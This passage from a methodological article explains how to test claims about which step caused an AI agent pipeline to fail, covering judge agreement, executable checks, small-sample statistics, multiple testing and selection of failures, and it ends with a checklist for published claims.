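"Fix the router" can describe several interventions. Replacing the router's output for one message is do(M₃ = m*). Changing the prompt or using a stronger model replaces the function f₃, which may or may not produce m*. In Yoon and Kim's experiments, a reference output helped, correction examples did harm, and rewritten instructions and a stronger model made almost no difference. A result for one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. A published claim should include the exact text, model and settings so that another developer can make the same change.

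The tester also needs to define exactly what makes a step responsible. Mahale applied two rules for finding the responsible step to 60 runs of a simulated pipeline. Shah's point-of-commitment rule always selected the tool call that carried out the decision. The other rule, which selected the step with the largest effect under shared noise, usually selected the earlier retrieval. The two rules gave different answers in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable and the other finds which choice made the difference. A developer needs Shah's rule to add a last check before an irreversible action, but probably needs the other rule to improve the agent's decisions.

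### Judges, references and executable checks

To test their judge, Yoon and Kim had GPT-4o rescore 50 of the tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.772 over all four components but only 0.128 for the router, which is central to the paper's argument. Yet the judges agreed 80% of the time on whether the router's severity was at least 0.5.

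These two figures are compatible. If two judges each call 90% of outputs faulty, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. Yoon and Kim similarly attribute the low alpha to both judges giving most of the router's outputs a severity of about 0.95. GPT-4o also rated the router worse than the rewriter in 42 of the 50 tasks. The ranking of the two components is therefore more reliable than the low alpha suggests, but the scores don't reliably show which of the router's errors were worst.

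For the repair, Yoon and Kim chose the router's five correction examples by severity and broke ties by task number. If many errors tied at 0.95, the task numbers largely determined which ones went into the prompt. This makes it more plausible that badly chosen examples caused the harm.

Agreement between the judges can't reveal an error they share. Both compared the outputs with the same references from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if a reference was wrong, both would have penalised a correct answer. The tool-match measure uses the same references. Using models from different companies doesn't remove this bias. Yoon and Kim leave human evaluation to future work, but even a small sample of human ratings would show how often the references were wrong.

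An executable check does not need a judge. Canale and Soulis compare refunds, cancellations, stock movements and e-mails with the expected result. In their test on 720 generated tasks, a program that knew the right actions always passed, and doing nothing always failed.

But such a check covers only what its author specified. In Liu and Lu's study, the verdict stayed the same in four runs whose databases differed. The check can also interfere with the experiment. When they ran AppWorld's checker before exporting the databases for comparison, it redirected the export to a different copy of the data. This would have reduced the number of qualifying runs from 68 to 58, although the original results were intact. Liu and Lu avoided the problem by saving the state first.

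### What four successes in five can show

In the 44-step run that Canale and Soulis describe, e-mails from two of the diagnosing models succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations. The observed success rate is 80%, but the true rate p could be quite different. An exact 95% confidence interval leaves out values of p that would make the result too surprising. The lower limit is the p at which four or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

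5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.28.

The upper limit is the p at which four or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.995.

The revised e-mail succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to more than 99%. The agent's original e-mail succeeded in 1 of 5, which gives an interval from 0.5% to 72%. If the two e-mails were equally good, the five successes would split 4 to 1 or more unevenly about 21% of the time. With ten continuations of each e-mail, a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Smaller improvements take far more runs to detect. A developer would need about 80 continuations of each e-mail to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%.

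Five continuations per failure can be enough for an average over many failures. Canale and Soulis's best model scored +51.3 points over 62 failures, with an interval from +40 to +63. But more continuations of the same failure can't replace more failures, because they provide no information about other tasks. Related tasks also add less information than independent ones. Liu and Lu's 71 failures, for example, came from only 32 families of tasks.

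Testing every step of a run makes false alarms likely. Suppose a developer tests 66 steps and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If the tests are independent and no step matters, there is a 97% chance that at least one will seem to. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests corrects for this, but five continuations with the replacement and five with the original are then too few to identify any step. Even if the replacement succeeded every time and the original never did, the p-value would be 0.008, above the corrected threshold of 0.0008. Seven of each could just meet the threshold. Screening the steps with a few runs, then retesting the most promising one with fresh continuations, takes fewer runs. The fresh runs also give a fairer estimate of the effect, because chance probably exaggerated the first-round result of the step that looked best.

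The same caution applies to whole systems. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ten evaluations of an unchanged agent gave success rates from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who evaluated an agent once before changing its prompt and once after could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

### Selected failures and new tasks

Researchers often select failures that suit the test. Canale and Soulis started with 124 failures and kept half of them, after removing those that didn't recur reliably. They also set aside runs that reached the step limit, since a single action can't repair inefficiency. The remaining results are easier to interpret, but they are weak evidence of how often a single correction would repair an ordinary failure. A study should report how many failures it removed at each stage and why.

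Such failures may also become rare as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new ones from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but only 3 failures in 210 attempts recurred reliably. When the software restored those three runs and repeated the original action, the agent recovered at least 60% of the time, so none qualified.

A diagnosis that is right for the cases tested may not hold for others. Yoon and Kim's experiments cover only the first action of each task. They expect the pattern to hold over a whole conversation, but call this "plausibility, not evidence". Their tests of repairs all use one arrangement of components and one set of retail tasks. A shop with a different pipeline could reuse their method, but it would have to measure its own components. It should also repeat the test after changing a model, since the new model may make different mistakes and respond differently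 to the same correction.

### A checklist for published claims

- Did the researchers re-run the system, or did a model predict what would have happened?
- Did they compare the restored state with the original run, including random numbers and anything else that later steps use?
- Did a control restart from the same point with the original action?
- Could the next component have received the replacement in normal operation, and does the edited history agree with the state of the world?
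- Does the claim specify the exact output, prompt, model and settings that changed?
- Does the score come from an executable check, or from a judge and references that people have tested?
- How many continuations, steps and separate failures did the researchers test, and how many failures did they leave out?
- Did the repair work on new tasks, and did it break any that had worked before?
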